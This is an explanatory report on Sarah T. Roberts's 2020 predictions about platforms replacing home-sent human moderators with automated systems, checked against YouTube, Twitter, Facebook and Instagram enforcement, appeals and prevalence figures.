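# Sarah T. Roberts on the Shift to Automated Content Moderation in 2020

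## What happened in March 2020 and what Roberts predicted

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent most of their content moderators home and gave much of the work to automated systems. Content moderation means checking users' posts, images and videos against a platform's rules and removing what breaks them. Sarah T. Roberts, who teaches information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had studied moderators for about a decade by then and had published an ethnography of them, *Behind the Screen* (2019). Harvard's Shorenstein Center, in its introduction to the seminar *Commercial Content Moderation during the Pandemic* (2020), credits her with coining the term "commercial content moderation", which means the paid review of users' posts on behalf of a platform, mostly by contract workers. In essays and interviews between March and July 2020,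 she predicted that the software would remove a lot of content that broke no rules, and she warned against letting the emergency measure become normal practice.

### Moderation before the pandemic

The largest platforms bought most of their moderation from outside firms. *Digital Humanity*, Roberts's essay for the online journal Flow, describes a worldwide network of sites much like call centers, staffed to cover a wide range of languages and regional knowledge. She put the global workforce in the six figures and called that estimate extremely conservative. The Philippines competed with India for the business and held so much of it that Roberts described the country as "where social media content goes to be screened." Having many sites gave the platforms some protection if a storm or a power failure closed one. But most firms were already running at capacity, so the loss of a major site would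 be noticeable.

Companies also used two kinds of software alongside these people. Matching software compares each new upload with stored material already known to break the rules and catches copies. A classifier is a machine-learning program trained on posts that people have already sorted. It scores how likely a new post is to break a given rule, and the company picks a threshold above which it acts, such as by removing the post or adding it to a reviewer's queue. Both methods lead to some over-removal, which is taking down posts that break no rule, and some under-enforcement, which is leaving up posts that do. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more violations but also takes down more posts that break no rule.

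Before the pandemic, a person usually reviewed content flagged by software before it was removed. On YouTube, machine learning flagged suspect videos and sent them to human moderators, who decided whether to remove them. Tubefilter (2020) reported more than 10,000 such moderators.

Roberts had explained in November 2018 why she thought the human step mattered. She was speaking on a panel, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Moderating Online Content With the Help of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society and Tiffany Li of Yale Law School. Caplan had said that automation worked well for spam, child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Roberts agreed, and attributed this to repetition rather than to how bad the material is. People post the same videos over and over, so the software is running what she called "a complex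 matching process." Hate speech is usually new, and a reader has to know who is talking to whom and about what to judge it. She said such cases "cannot just be automated away."

The presider asked whether AI was ready for rules that change from week to week. "Well, in a word no," Roberts answered. She said the companies often lacked staff who understood a crisis in, say, Myanmar, and she did not see how they could encode an understanding they did not have. She argues much the same in her book. In the Columbia Law Review article *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, Sylvain (2019) cites the book for the view that machine filtering suits some moderation work but most of it needs human screeners.

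Her 2018 explanation fits matching better than it fits classifiers. A classifier doesn't need an earlier copy of a post. It works from resemblance, so it can score an insult that nobody has typed before, though how well it does so is an open question. Caplan also noted that some hate speech and disinformation does recirculate, through bots and fake accounts, so automation can be used against it. Matching also makes errors. Company representatives had told her they were unsure how many false positives were in the databases of terrorist material, and when a video is wrongly listed, matching removes every copy of it.

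Roberts also said on that panel that outsiders already struggled to learn how the companies made decisions, and that once a company puts everything through an algorithm, "accountability becomes all the more difficult."

### The week of March 16

The first disruption came in the Philippines, where the government put metropolitan Manila, a city of some 12 million people, under a month-long quarantine in mid-March. The restrictions soon covered much of the island of Luzon. Roberts wrote that Manila closed in the 72 hours before Facebook's announcement, and she thought that Facebook "may have had little choice in the matter." She inferred this link herself, as Facebook's statement mentioned public health and the safety of its workers but not Manila.

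All three companies made their announcements on March 16. In a help-page notice posted at 17:00 UTC, YouTube (2020) warned of "some accidental removal" of content that broke no policy. YouTube explained on its blog for video creators that automated systems would now remove some videos without human review first. A removed video would bring a strike against the account only if YouTube was highly confident that the video broke the rules. Creators could still appeal, but they would wait longer for an answer.

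Twitter (2020) said it had increased its use of machine learning "to take a wide range of actions on potentially abusive and manipulative content." It acknowledged that its automated systems can lack the context that its staff bring and might make mistakes, so it promised not to permanently suspend any account based only on automated decisions.

Facebook came last, at 8:46 p.m. Pacific time. On its running page of pandemic updates, Facebook (2020) said that over the course of the week it would send home all contract workers who review content, on full pay and until further notice. It expected no "noticeable" effect on users, but said it might respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Three days later, on March 19, it said "we expect to make more mistakes." Staff would look first at the reports with the greatest potential for harm, and would never get to some of the others. People whose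 posts Facebook removed could say that they disagreed, but the company "likely won't review content a second time."

The three companies warned of the same errors but offered different protection against them. YouTube kept its appeals, and Twitter ruled out the harshest penalty. Facebook suspended most second reviews and said that its automated systems would also disable accounts. In *As content moderators go home, content could go down* (2020), Dia Kayyali of WITNESS, a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, called YouTube and Twitter relatively clear and asked Facebook to promise not to shut accounts down. Facebook's fuller statement, published after Kayyali's post, did not contain that promise.

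On a press call on March 18, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was moving its most sensitive work, on suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism, from contractors to full-time employees, and adding people to it (Facebook, 2020, transcript). Other categories would get less attention, and there "we may be a little less effective in the near term." When the journalist Casey Newton asked how far Facebook would rely on AI, Zuckerberg pointed to its transparency reports, which cover about 20 categories of harmful content. Of the terrorist content Facebook removed, he said, its systems found 98 or 99 percent before anyone saw it.

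That percentage is a share of what Facebook took down. A system could score 99 percent while removing thousands of innocent posts, or while missing most of the violations on the site, as long as users did not find them either. Zuckerberg added that the training of such systems degrades over time without people.

Facebook's offices were without contractors for only a short time. On April 21 Facebook said it would bring a small number of them back in the coming weeks, on a voluntary basis, with masks, gloves and temperature checks.

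### Why the work did not simply move into homes

Roberts called this perhaps the most important question people had asked her, and she answered it in the Flow essay. Data protection rules and privacy agreements in various countries may forbid moderators to open users' posts at home. Moderation sites are often so secure that workers can't bring anything onto the floor. Moderators use software that the platforms build and maintain internally, and the hardware and data routing they need take time to set up. Fixed home broadband is also much less common in the Philippines than in Ireland, where it is widespread.

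At a site, managers can also watch what workers do and what they fail to do. Roberts thought that losing this surveillance was "possibly a deal-breaker" by itself.

Her last reason was the strain on the workers. Moderators go through thousands of images and videos, many of them distressing, and they rely on colleagues and sometimes on a counselor at the site. Zuckerberg said something similar on the press call: in offices, the company could provide mental health support and make people take breaks, but it could hardly enforce either in the homes of workers it did not employ directly. Roberts was more critical of the counseling, citing a report in The Intercept that workplace therapists had told Accenture's management what its contract workers had said to them.

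Few of these obstacles are absolute. Roberts wrote that plenty of people already moderated from home, as contractors or through websites that pay by the small task. Facebook said that some contract reviewers would work remotely. Kayyali went further and argued that technology companies should employ moderators directly, with the same pay and benefits as their other employees, and let them work from home. On that view, the work was tied to secure sites in large part because the companies had chosen to outsource it and keep it secret.

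### Roberts's commentary, March to July 2020

Roberts finished the Flow essay on the evening of March 17, and the journal published it on March 19, according to UCLA's *Home is No Place for Content Moderation Work*. She had made her first forecast eleven days earlier, she writes, when she told a reporter how a shutdown in the Philippines would affect the American platforms. Automated tools could deal with spam, pornography, copyright violations and other "already known-bad material," but they were blunt, though a company could set them to be more selective or to catch more material. A forced switch to them would disrupt the platforms, and users might see the quality drop.

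By March 17, Roberts thought her prediction was coming true. That day, Facebook's spam filter had been deleting ordinary news links, a fault the company said was unrelated to the staffing change. Roberts suspected the two were related, but in a footnote she calls this a guess. Her main text is less cautious, presenting the episode as a case of "overzealous and undersophisticated AI tools" removing reasonable posts.

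In the essay, Roberts says that a platform without its moderators can either let the software over-police or switch it off and fill up with spam and abuse. One moderator in her book called the internet without workers like him "a cesspool." Roberts predicted that companies would choose over-policing: "Ultimately, the firms will decide for the former." Her reasons were brand protection and legal mandates, mostly from outside the United States. On the panel in 2018, she had also named brand management as the main reason companies moderate at all, and Li had predicted that laws with very short removal deadlines would lead companies to take down too much.

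Much of the rest of the essay is about labor. Roberts compares moderation to just-in-time manufacturing, in which a company keeps no slack and one closed factory stops everything downstream. She expected that the moderators' absence would make many users aware for the first time of the people who had kept the sites usable. She left open whether the public would then value those people more.

Three weeks later, Roberts was more worried about rights. Her next essay, *Fewer Humans Are Moderating Facebook Content. That's Worrying* (2020), appeared in Slate on April 8 and starts from the word "mistake," which all three companies had used. Platforms make exceptions to their rules, and may allow a bloody video because it records an unlawful attack on civilians. A person can recognize that exception, but a tool built to detect gore detects only the gore. The company would consider removing such a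 video a mistake, but Roberts writes that human rights and free expression groups would call it an infringement of the right to create, access and circulate information.

Roberts also predicted that the shift would do the most harm to political and social advocacy and footage from conflict zones. Her example is the Syrian activists who had spent countless hours persuading platforms to keep their videos up, which depended on having a human moderator to talk to. Her evidence comes from WITNESS and its partners. She quotes Kayyali's post, in which Kayyali argues against automated moderation based on its record before the pandemic ("There's no reason to expect it's suddenly going to work now"). Kayyali was still asking human rights defenders to report new removals, so in April neither Kayyali nor Roberts had figures on how the change was affecting conflict footage.

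The other new argument in the Slate essay is that outside auditing, already difficult when people and software shared the work, would now be nearly impossible. Roberts calls the tools a "worrisome black box." A reporter or researcher can ask a moderator about the job, but Roberts wishes "good luck" to anyone hoping to question an algorithm about its decisions in the same way.

Roberts writes that the companies had made "unwitting beta testers of us all," and she closes by pleading that the test "not become status quo." She wanted a public debate first, about the policies as well as the tools, and said she would "only then" even consider fully automated moderation as the first line of policing, but she did not demand a permanent ban on automation. Gerrard (2020), in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*, quotes a similar warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation,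 a digital rights group, which had written on April 2 that "protocols adopted in times of crisis often persist when the crisis is over."

By May, Roberts had user reactions to report. In *The Workers Who Keep the Web Safe in an Unsafe World* (Sinders, 2020), an interview for the blog of the software company Glitch, she said of the change, "it's not the flipping of a switch, with the people or AI." She said that each platform had its own arrangements and that the shift had probably been gradual. She again called AI a broad and blunt tool, and linked over-removal to its proactive use, which catches posts before anyone has complained about them.

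But the story Roberts told from her own correspondence is about the opposite error, leaving up posts that should be removed. Someone had reported abusive hate speech, completed every step of the form, and then learned that the platform had "deprioritized" the report. In her two essays, Roberts writes much more about posts wrongly removed than about posts wrongly left up. The interview partly corrects that imbalance, because a platform with fewer reviewers can make both errors at once, deleting what its software catches and ignoring what its users report. Roberts thought this might be the first time users had grasped that people handled their reports, and that "when they are gone, there is no one to pick up the slack."

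On July 8 she took part in a webinar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Its question, set by Omaar (2020) in *Can Algorithms Tackle the 'Infodemic'?*, was whether algorithms could help against the flood of false claims about the virus. The other speaker was Rachel Thomas, who directed the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco. In her best-known line from the event, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Algorithms Can Assist With the 'Infodemic', But Have Limitations* (2020), Roberts said of an algorithm that labels a picture correctly, "It might know, for example, that a cat is a cat." She said it does this using a massive database of shapes, with no social, historical or biological sense of what a cat is. This is a fair description of a classifier, and it updates her 2018 account, which was about copies. But a program can lack any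 sense of what a cat is and still label cats very accurately, so the remark alone does not settle how often such a program will be wrong about a post.

She said at the same event that full automation had "always been the aspiration" of the companies. By her account, then, the emergency pushed them in a direction they already wanted to go.

Courthouse News reports that in July Roberts asked why Facebook, which removes so much on other grounds, could not also remove dangerous claims, such as that the coronavirus is a hoax and nobody should wear a mask. She accepted that no company could hire enough people to watch every livestream, and suggested that users should earn the right to broadcast live by building up a clean record. She admitted that this would disadvantage people trying to show human rights abuses as they happen, who were among the users she had wanted to protect in April.

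### Six claims

Roberts makes six claims across these essays and interviews, though she never lists them together. Four are forecasts that events could prove wrong. The other two are warnings about a harm that someone might still prevent, so they can be sound even if the harm never happens.

1. Machines will remove posts that a human reviewer would leave up. This is a forecast, from the Flow essay, where she expected the tools to keep producing "hits a human would not make." She gave no number, so it does not say how many more wrongful removals to expect.

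2. Firms will prefer over-removal to an unfiltered site. This is a forecast, and the most flatly worded of the six.

3. Users will notice the decline and discover the human workforce behind the sites. This is a forecast in two parts, and Roberts hedged it ("I suspect," "quite possibly"). People could notice worse moderation without ever learning who used to do it.

4. Conflict footage and political advocacy will suffer most. This is a warning, which she passed on from human rights groups. It is also a comparison, so testing it takes figures for other kinds of post as well.

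5. Outside auditing will become nearly impossible. This is a forecast about the companies' openness as much as about their software, and she came back to the subject in October 2020.

6. The emergency arrangement may become permanent. This is a warning, and the one on which the Slate essay ends.

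## YouTube and Twitter: the choice to remove too much

YouTube explained its choice in August 2020, when it published figures for April to June, its first full quarter with most reviewers away. In a normal quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rule. Without enough reviewers, YouTube saw two options. It could rely less on its software and enforce only what the remaining staff could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations on the site. Or it could let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would break no rule. "Because responsibility is our top priority, we chose the latter," the company wrote.

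Roberts had predicted this in March, in the second of her six claims. She was right about YouTube's decision, but she had described the alternative as an unfiltered site. YouTube turned down a milder option, which was to keep a smaller, more accurate operation going.

### What a looser threshold costs

In an invented example of the trade-off, users upload 1,000,000 videos, 20,000 of which break the rules, and the company can set its classifier's threshold at one of two levels.

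| Threshold | Videos removed | Violations removed | Innocent videos removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 | 5,750 |
| Looser | 36,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |

The looser setting catches 3,750 more violations but wrongly removes 17,250 more innocent videos, or between four and five for every extra violation caught. The ratio is this high because innocent uploads outnumber violations 49 to 1. At the looser setting, the classifier wrongly removes less than 2 percent of innocent uploads, but these make up half of everything it takes down. The company's claim that it catches 90 percent of violations and a critic's claim that half its removals are mistakes would both be true.

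Whether the trade is worth making depends on the violation. Most people would accept more errors to stop a terrorist recruitment video than a misleading advertisement. YouTube reasoned this way and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular.

### The second quarter of 2020

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than in any previous quarter. Press reports disagree about the quarter before that. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives 6.1 million. The higher figure comes from YouTube's transparency report, which both Tubefilter and WARC, a marketing research company, used as their source. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections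 to the report, lists no revision of that figure. TheWrap also writes that removals "nearly" doubled, which fits 6.1 million but not 5.6 million.

So removals rose by about 87 percent, a little less than the "more than double" in YouTube's own post. The first quarter was also low, about two million removals below normal according to WARC. That makes a normal quarter roughly eight million, and the record about 40 percent higher.

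| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Restored videos as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Software was first to flag 10,849,634 of the removed videos, about 95 percent, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Ordinary users were first to flag 382,499. The 95 percent is the share of removed videos that software noticed first, not the share it removed on its own. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* confused the two in reporting the equivalent figure for late 2019, explaining that automatic flagging meant removal "without any human involvement." Software flagged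 about 90 percent of the removed videos in that quarter, but reviewers still checked most flagged videos before YouTube took them down. The percentage therefore hardly changed when the reviewers left. YouTube's post doesn't give the number of videos that software removed without any human check, which would be much more useful for testing Roberts's first claim.

Removals rose most sharply where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy. Those for violent extremism went from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap. Child safety was the largest category, with 3.8 million removals according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, and it includes dares and challenges that people post innocently. YouTube said that removals of suspected extremism and of material potentially harmful to children had more than tripled, though TheWrap reported that child safety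 removals only doubled. YouTube also admitted that it had removed more innocent material in these areas.

Extremism rules are the most likely to catch the war footage that Roberts worried about in April. YouTube's totals don't separate a militant group's propaganda from a witness's recording of an attack, so they don't show whether conflict footage was affected most.

### What appeals can measure

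An appeal comes close to a direct test of Roberts's first claim, that machines will remove posts a human reviewer would leave up. Google's *Appeals*, a page of its transparency report, explains that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at the video again and either upholds or reverses the removal. In the second quarter of 2020, these reviewers reversed half of the removals they looked at, up from one in four. Creators had appealed almost the same share of removals in both periods, so the reversal rate rose because more of the appealed videos had not broken the rules, rather than because creators had become much more or less willing to appeal.

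That is good evidence for the claim but not quite proof, because YouTube didn't separate appeals against machine decisions from appeals against human ones. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and a quarter of appeals had succeeded in the first three months of the year, when people still made most of the decisions. The change was in how often contested decisions turned out to be wrong.

The 161,000 restored videos are about 1.4 percent of all removals. This is a minimum for the error rate, since creators whose videos were wrongly removed may not have noticed or bothered to appeal. YouTube's leniency probably reduced appeals further, because creators who received no strike had no account penalty to contest and so had less reason to appeal.

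Applying the 50 percent to all removals would be just as wrong. It would imply about 5.7 million wrongful removals, which the data don't support, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. A spammer who loses a hundred copies of the same scam has little to gain by requesting human review, and Axios counted 3.2 million removals for spam. The real error rate could be close to 1.4 percent or well above it.

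Even the minimum is approximate. Creators have 30 days to appeal, and Google counts a restored video in the quarter when it is restored, so YouTube had removed some of the 161,000 before April, and it restored some of the videos it removed in June after the quarter ended. A senior reviewer can also uphold the removal of a video that broke no rules.

YouTube could have measured the error directly by having people review a random sample of removed videos. It does something similar for the opposite error, leaving up videos that break the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain that reviewers judge a sample of watched videos, which the company uses to estimate the share of all views that go to videos that break the rules. Because of the pandemic, YouTube was short of reviewers in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, so part of this data may not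 be representative. The FAQs list everything the enforcement report covers, and the list does not include a sampled error rate for removals.

Comment removals are even harder to judge because the appeals data cover only videos. Tubefilter reports that YouTube removed 2.1 billion comments in the second quarter, three times as many as in the first.

### YouTube's defence

YouTube argued that its mistakes did limited damage. It had withheld most strikes for unreviewed removals, as it promised in March, and it assigned extra people to appeals. The number of channels it shut down supports this a little, since it stayed at about two million in both quarters while video removals nearly doubled. But spam accounts for most of these shutdowns, so the total would not have changed much even if a fair number of ordinary creators had lost their channels.

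Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, made a different argument in a September 2020 interview with Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy of the Financial Times. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reprints it. Mohan said that more than half of the removed videos had no views when they came down, and more than 80 percent had fewer than ten. He called this "the power of machines."

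The published figures are a little less flattering. MyJoyOnline reports that three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. Axios reports that 42 percent had no views, 24 percent had one to ten and 24 percent had more than ten, which adds up to only 90 percent. The 42 is probably a misprint for 52, which would bring the total to 100 and match both MyJoyOnline's figure and Mohan's "more than half."

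Fifty-two percent is low for YouTube. In Google's log of corrections, the share of removed videos that came down before anyone had watched them never fell below 64.7 percent in any quarter from late 2017 to the end of 2019. Those older figures cover only videos that software flagged, but software flagged about 95 percent of the videos removed in the spring of 2020, so the change of definition can't account for the gap. Mohan did not explain why YouTube caught a smaller share of videos before their first view when it gave its software more freedom.

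Mohan's argument also works much better for videos that broke the rules than for those that didn't. The system is meant to remove violent videos before anyone sees them, but removing an innocent video that early deprives its maker of the whole audience.

Mohan conceded in the same interview that machines could find videos that might be harmful but were often not so good at deciding which ones to remove. He said trained people made "more nuanced" decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. Roberts had said something similar about hate speech on the 2018 panel. The reporters wrote that a significant proportion of the extra videos removed had broken no rules, though neither they nor Mohan gave a figure.

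By then YouTube had begun bringing reviewers back, though the interview doesn't show how many. The Financial Times reported that YouTube had "reverted to using more human moderators," and in August the company had said it was assigning returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most effect. Tubefilter asked how many reviewers YouTube had sent home, how many had returned and when the rest would follow, but its article contains no answers.

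YouTube's motives are harder to determine. The company cited responsibility and user safety, while Roberts had expected brand protection and legal mandates to decide the matter. The Financial Times noted that platforms that police themselves badly risk losing advertisers, and that some brands had extended their July boycott of Facebook to YouTube. The pressure Roberts described was clearly real, but the boycott came months after YouTube's decision and can't have caused it.

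YouTube was still slow to remove some content, even while it removed too much elsewhere. *Covid-related misinformation on YouTube* (2020), a memo from the University of Oxford, identified 8,105 videos about the virus that circulated on social media between October 2019 and June 2020 and that YouTube eventually removed as false. Among the videos with known dates, removal took 41 days on average. Some of that time was before the reviewers went home, so the delay was not all due to the pandemic. But someone has to understand these videos before judging them, so lowering a threshold helps much less with them.

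### Twitter's first half of 2020

Twitter's report for January to June 2020 suggests that it didn't make the same choice as YouTube, since that choice should have increased enforcement in nearly every category. Twitter said it had increased its use of automation, yet it acted against 35 percent fewer accounts for hateful conduct than in the previous six months, 34 percent fewer for abuse and 49 percent fewer for promoting suicide or self-harm. Enforcement against intimate images shared without consent fell by 58 percent.

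Enforcement increased in other categories. It rose by 68 percent for child sexual exploitation, and Twitter removed 5 percent more accounts for terrorism and violent extremism. In both areas, Twitter could match uploads against shared databases of known material, a task Roberts had said machines do well. But Twitter had also added staff to its work on child exploitation, and enforcement against posting people's private information also rose by 68 percent, even though a program can't easily tell whether someone agreed to have their address published.

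Action against hate fell even though Twitter had widened its hateful conduct policy in March 2020 to cover attacks over age, disability and disease. Enforcement had also been growing before the pandemic. Twitter (2020) reported a 47 percent rise in locked or suspended accounts for the second half of 2019. The company blamed the fall on the disruption to its work and said its teams were trying to get back to "strong pre-COVID levels."

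In the second half of 2020, Twitter acted against 1,126,990 accounts for hateful conduct, up from 635,415, and action against abuse rose by 142 percent. Twitter credited better machine learning for part of the rise in abuse cases, and it widened its hate policy twice more, so returning staff were not the only reason for the increases. The totals for all rules in *Twitter Reports 82% Rise in Accounts Actioned in Second Half of 2020* (Nadeem, 2021) imply that Twitter acted against about 1.9 million accounts in the first half of the year and 3.5 million in the second.

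These numbers suggest that Twitter was more likely doing too little in the spring of 2020 than too much, which counts against Roberts's second claim. It may still have done both, with software punishing innocent accounts while abusive ones waited for a human reviewer. The published summary can't rule this out, because it has no figures for appeals or reversed decisions and doesn't separate decisions made by software alone from those made by people. The half-year totals also combine about eleven weeks before the March announcement with fifteen weeks after it. Nobody outside the company could use them to check whether Twitter had kept its promise not to suspend accounts permanently on a machine's decision alone.

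After a hearing in November 2020, senators asked for more information. *Questions from Senator Tillis* contains Twitter's written replies to several of them. Ted Cruz asked how many times Twitter had acted against posts by candidates of each party, including actions it later reversed. Twitter replied that it did not track its users' political affiliation and referred him to its transparency reports. Elsewhere in the replies, it called mistakes "made either by a human or algorithm" inevitable but did not say how many it had made.

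## Facebook and Instagram: more hate speech removed, less self-harm material

### The spam-filter fault of March 17

On March 17, one day after announcing that its contract reviewers would go home, Facebook began deleting links to ordinary news articles and telling users they had broken its spam rules. In half an hour, Dia Kayyali of WITNESS collected examples that included an Atlantic article on social distancing, a Vice article on domestic abuse, an Axios report on Ohio's closed polling stations, and many fundraisers for people such as bar workers.

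Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, suggested on Twitter that the blocking of links might be the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight," according to Gizmodo's *Automated Facebook Anti-Spam System Goes Hog Wild, Blocks Links Including Covid-19 Info*. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed a faulty spam filter and called the problem "unrelated to any changes in our content moderator workforce." Roberts leaned towards Stamos's view in a footnote, but labelled it a guess.

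The Japan Times (2020) reported that Rosen later blamed an automated system that removes links to abusive websites, and said Facebook had restored all the posts. Zuckerberg called it "a completely separate system on spam," according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators*. No technical account seems to have followed, and nobody outside the company appears to have established the cause.

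The timing slightly favors Rosen. Facebook had said that contractors would leave over the course of the week, so many were probably still at work on the 17th. Spam filtering also depended very little on them, since even before the pandemic software found 99.9 percent of the spam Facebook acted on. But a bug unrelated to staffing can still last longer when fewer people are watching, so Stamos may have been partly right. As evidence for Roberts's first claim, the episode shows that a filter can delete posts no reviewer would have removed, but not that such errors became more common because the reviewers left.

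### The figures for 2020

The quarterly figures are better evidence, but they count content Facebook "took action on," which includes posts it covered with a warning as well as posts it removed. The table combines Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), a sheet of quarterly data, with the third-quarter figures that Rosen (2020) published three months later in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. Rosen also revised some of the second-quarter figures slightly, and the table uses his revisions for Instagram.

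| Content acted on | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 5 million | 1.7 million | 911,000 | not given |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 0.9 million | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 13.3 million | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 0.7 million | 1 million | 481,000 | 1 million |
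| Hate speech, Facebook | 5.7 million | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 34.9 million | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |

The pattern is clearest on Instagram, which acted on 79 percent less self-harm content in the first full quarter without most office reviewers, then returned to its earlier level in the next. Its action on child nudity and exploitation halved and then recovered. Both sites acted on more hate speech. Facebook's total more than doubled and stayed at that level, reaching 26.9 million in the last quarter of the year. Instagram's rose from 808,900 in the first quarter to more than 3 million in the second and 6.5 million in the third.

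Facebook's self-harm figures are harder to interpret. Before the fall from 1.7 million to 911,000, the figure had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in a quarter when reviewers were at their desks for about eleven of the thirteen weeks, so their departure can't explain most of that earlier drop. The 5 million was also twice the figure for the quarter before it. Measuring the pandemic's effect from the end of 2019 would therefore overstate it.

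### Why the categories moved apart

Facebook attributed the declines to a shortage of human reviewers. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) wrote that the company relied heavily on people to review material about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, and that they also helped improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies.

That second job makes the falls easier to understand. When a reviewer decides a new image breaks the rules, the company can add it to the material its matching software looks for, so one human decision may lead to thousands of removals. Instagram had just benefited from this process. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition*, Rosen (2020) credited better text and image matching with a 40 percent rise in action on self-harm content. With fewer reviewers adding new material, the software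 would have had less to match, even in categories where it finds nearly everything the company removes.

By May 12, most of the contractors could review content from home, Zuckerberg said on a press call, according to a transcript released by Facebook (2020). But Rosen told reporters in August that graphic material is "very hard for people to moderate" at home because they have other people around them (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information*, 2020). Roberts had given a similar reason in March for keeping the work out of homes.

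Fortune (2020) reported that Zuckerberg had said in March that the company was shifting its focus to suicide and self-harm, yet removals of self-harm content on Instagram then had the steepest fall in the table. Rosen responded that Facebook had still dealt with the most harmful content in these categories. That may be true, but he gave no breakdown by severity, so readers cannot check.

Rosen attributed the increase in hate speech removals to more automation. He wrote that Facebook had expanded automated enforcement in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its English detection in the first quarter, then expanded automation in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. Facebook showed that it could automate a very large number of removals, but it did not show that the software judged those posts correctly, which Roberts had doubted in 2018.

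The shortage of reviewers explains the figures for child nudity and exploitation less well. Action against this content fell by half on Instagram but rose slightly on Facebook, although Rosen had said in May that the two sites used the same detection and review systems. He also said that Facebook's were sometimes more advanced, because the company often built them there first. In his August post, he attributed the fall on Instagram to the shortage of reviewers but didn't explain why action hadn't fallen on Facebook too.

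### What a removal count cannot show

A rise in hate speech removals from 9.6 to 22.5 million could mean that people posted more hate speech, that Facebook found more of what was already there, or that it took down more posts that broke no rule. A fall in self-harm removals is just as ambiguous. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider needs measures of both what the company wrongly removed and what it missed, and Facebook lost much of both in the second quarter of 2020.

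Appeals were the measure of wrongful removals. In May, Rosen wrote that for seven weeks Facebook had not always been able to offer them. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that they fell to almost nothing in every category in the second quarter. Users could still tell the company that they disagreed, and Rosen says that Facebook reviewed many of these complaints and restored posts "when appropriate," which is more than the company had led people to expect in March. But with hardly any formal appeals, Facebook had no meaningful reinstatement rate, the share of appealed removals that a platform reverses. YouTube's rate doubled that spring, but it is unknown whether Facebook's would have too.

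Facebook also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself, so its figures still contain some evidence of error. Gizmodo noticed that these restorations "skyrocketed" in two categories, to 533,000 posts removed under the terrorism rules and 135,000 removed under the rules on organized hate. The first number equals about 6 percent of the 8.7 million pieces of terrorism content that Facebook acted on in the quarter. The comparison is inexact because Facebook may have removed some of the restored posts before that quarter, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company also restores content when circumstances change. Even so, half a million restorations in one category, with practically no appeals, suggest a lot of over-removal and are the best support in Facebook's figures for Roberts's first claim.

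Facebook measures what it missed by prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are of rule-breaking material. It estimates this much as YouTube does, by having reviewers judge a sample of what people saw. Rosen called prevalence perhaps the most important of the company's metrics. Every view of a harmful post counts toward it, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing.

Estimating prevalence takes reviewers, and in the spring Facebook moved them to other work. Zuckerberg said on the May call that it had "temporarily de-prioritized and stopped sampling and labeling content for measurement," so Facebook published no second-quarter prevalence estimates for adult nudity or for violent and graphic content. Facebook acted on 40 percent less violent and graphic content that quarter, and without the estimate nobody can tell whether people posted less of it or saw more of it.

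Facebook's published figure for how often users saw self-harm posts was very coarse. When a sample contains few or no violations, the company reports only an upper limit. In both May and August, it put the share of views at under 0.05 percent, or fewer than 5 in every 10,000. Exposure could have risen fourfold, from 1 view in 10,000 to 4, without changing the published figure.

The share of removed content that Facebook's software finds before users report it, another statistic the company favors, did not reflect the drop in action against self-harm material either. For self-harm content on Facebook, it stayed at about 98 percent while the amount of content acted on fell by nearly half.

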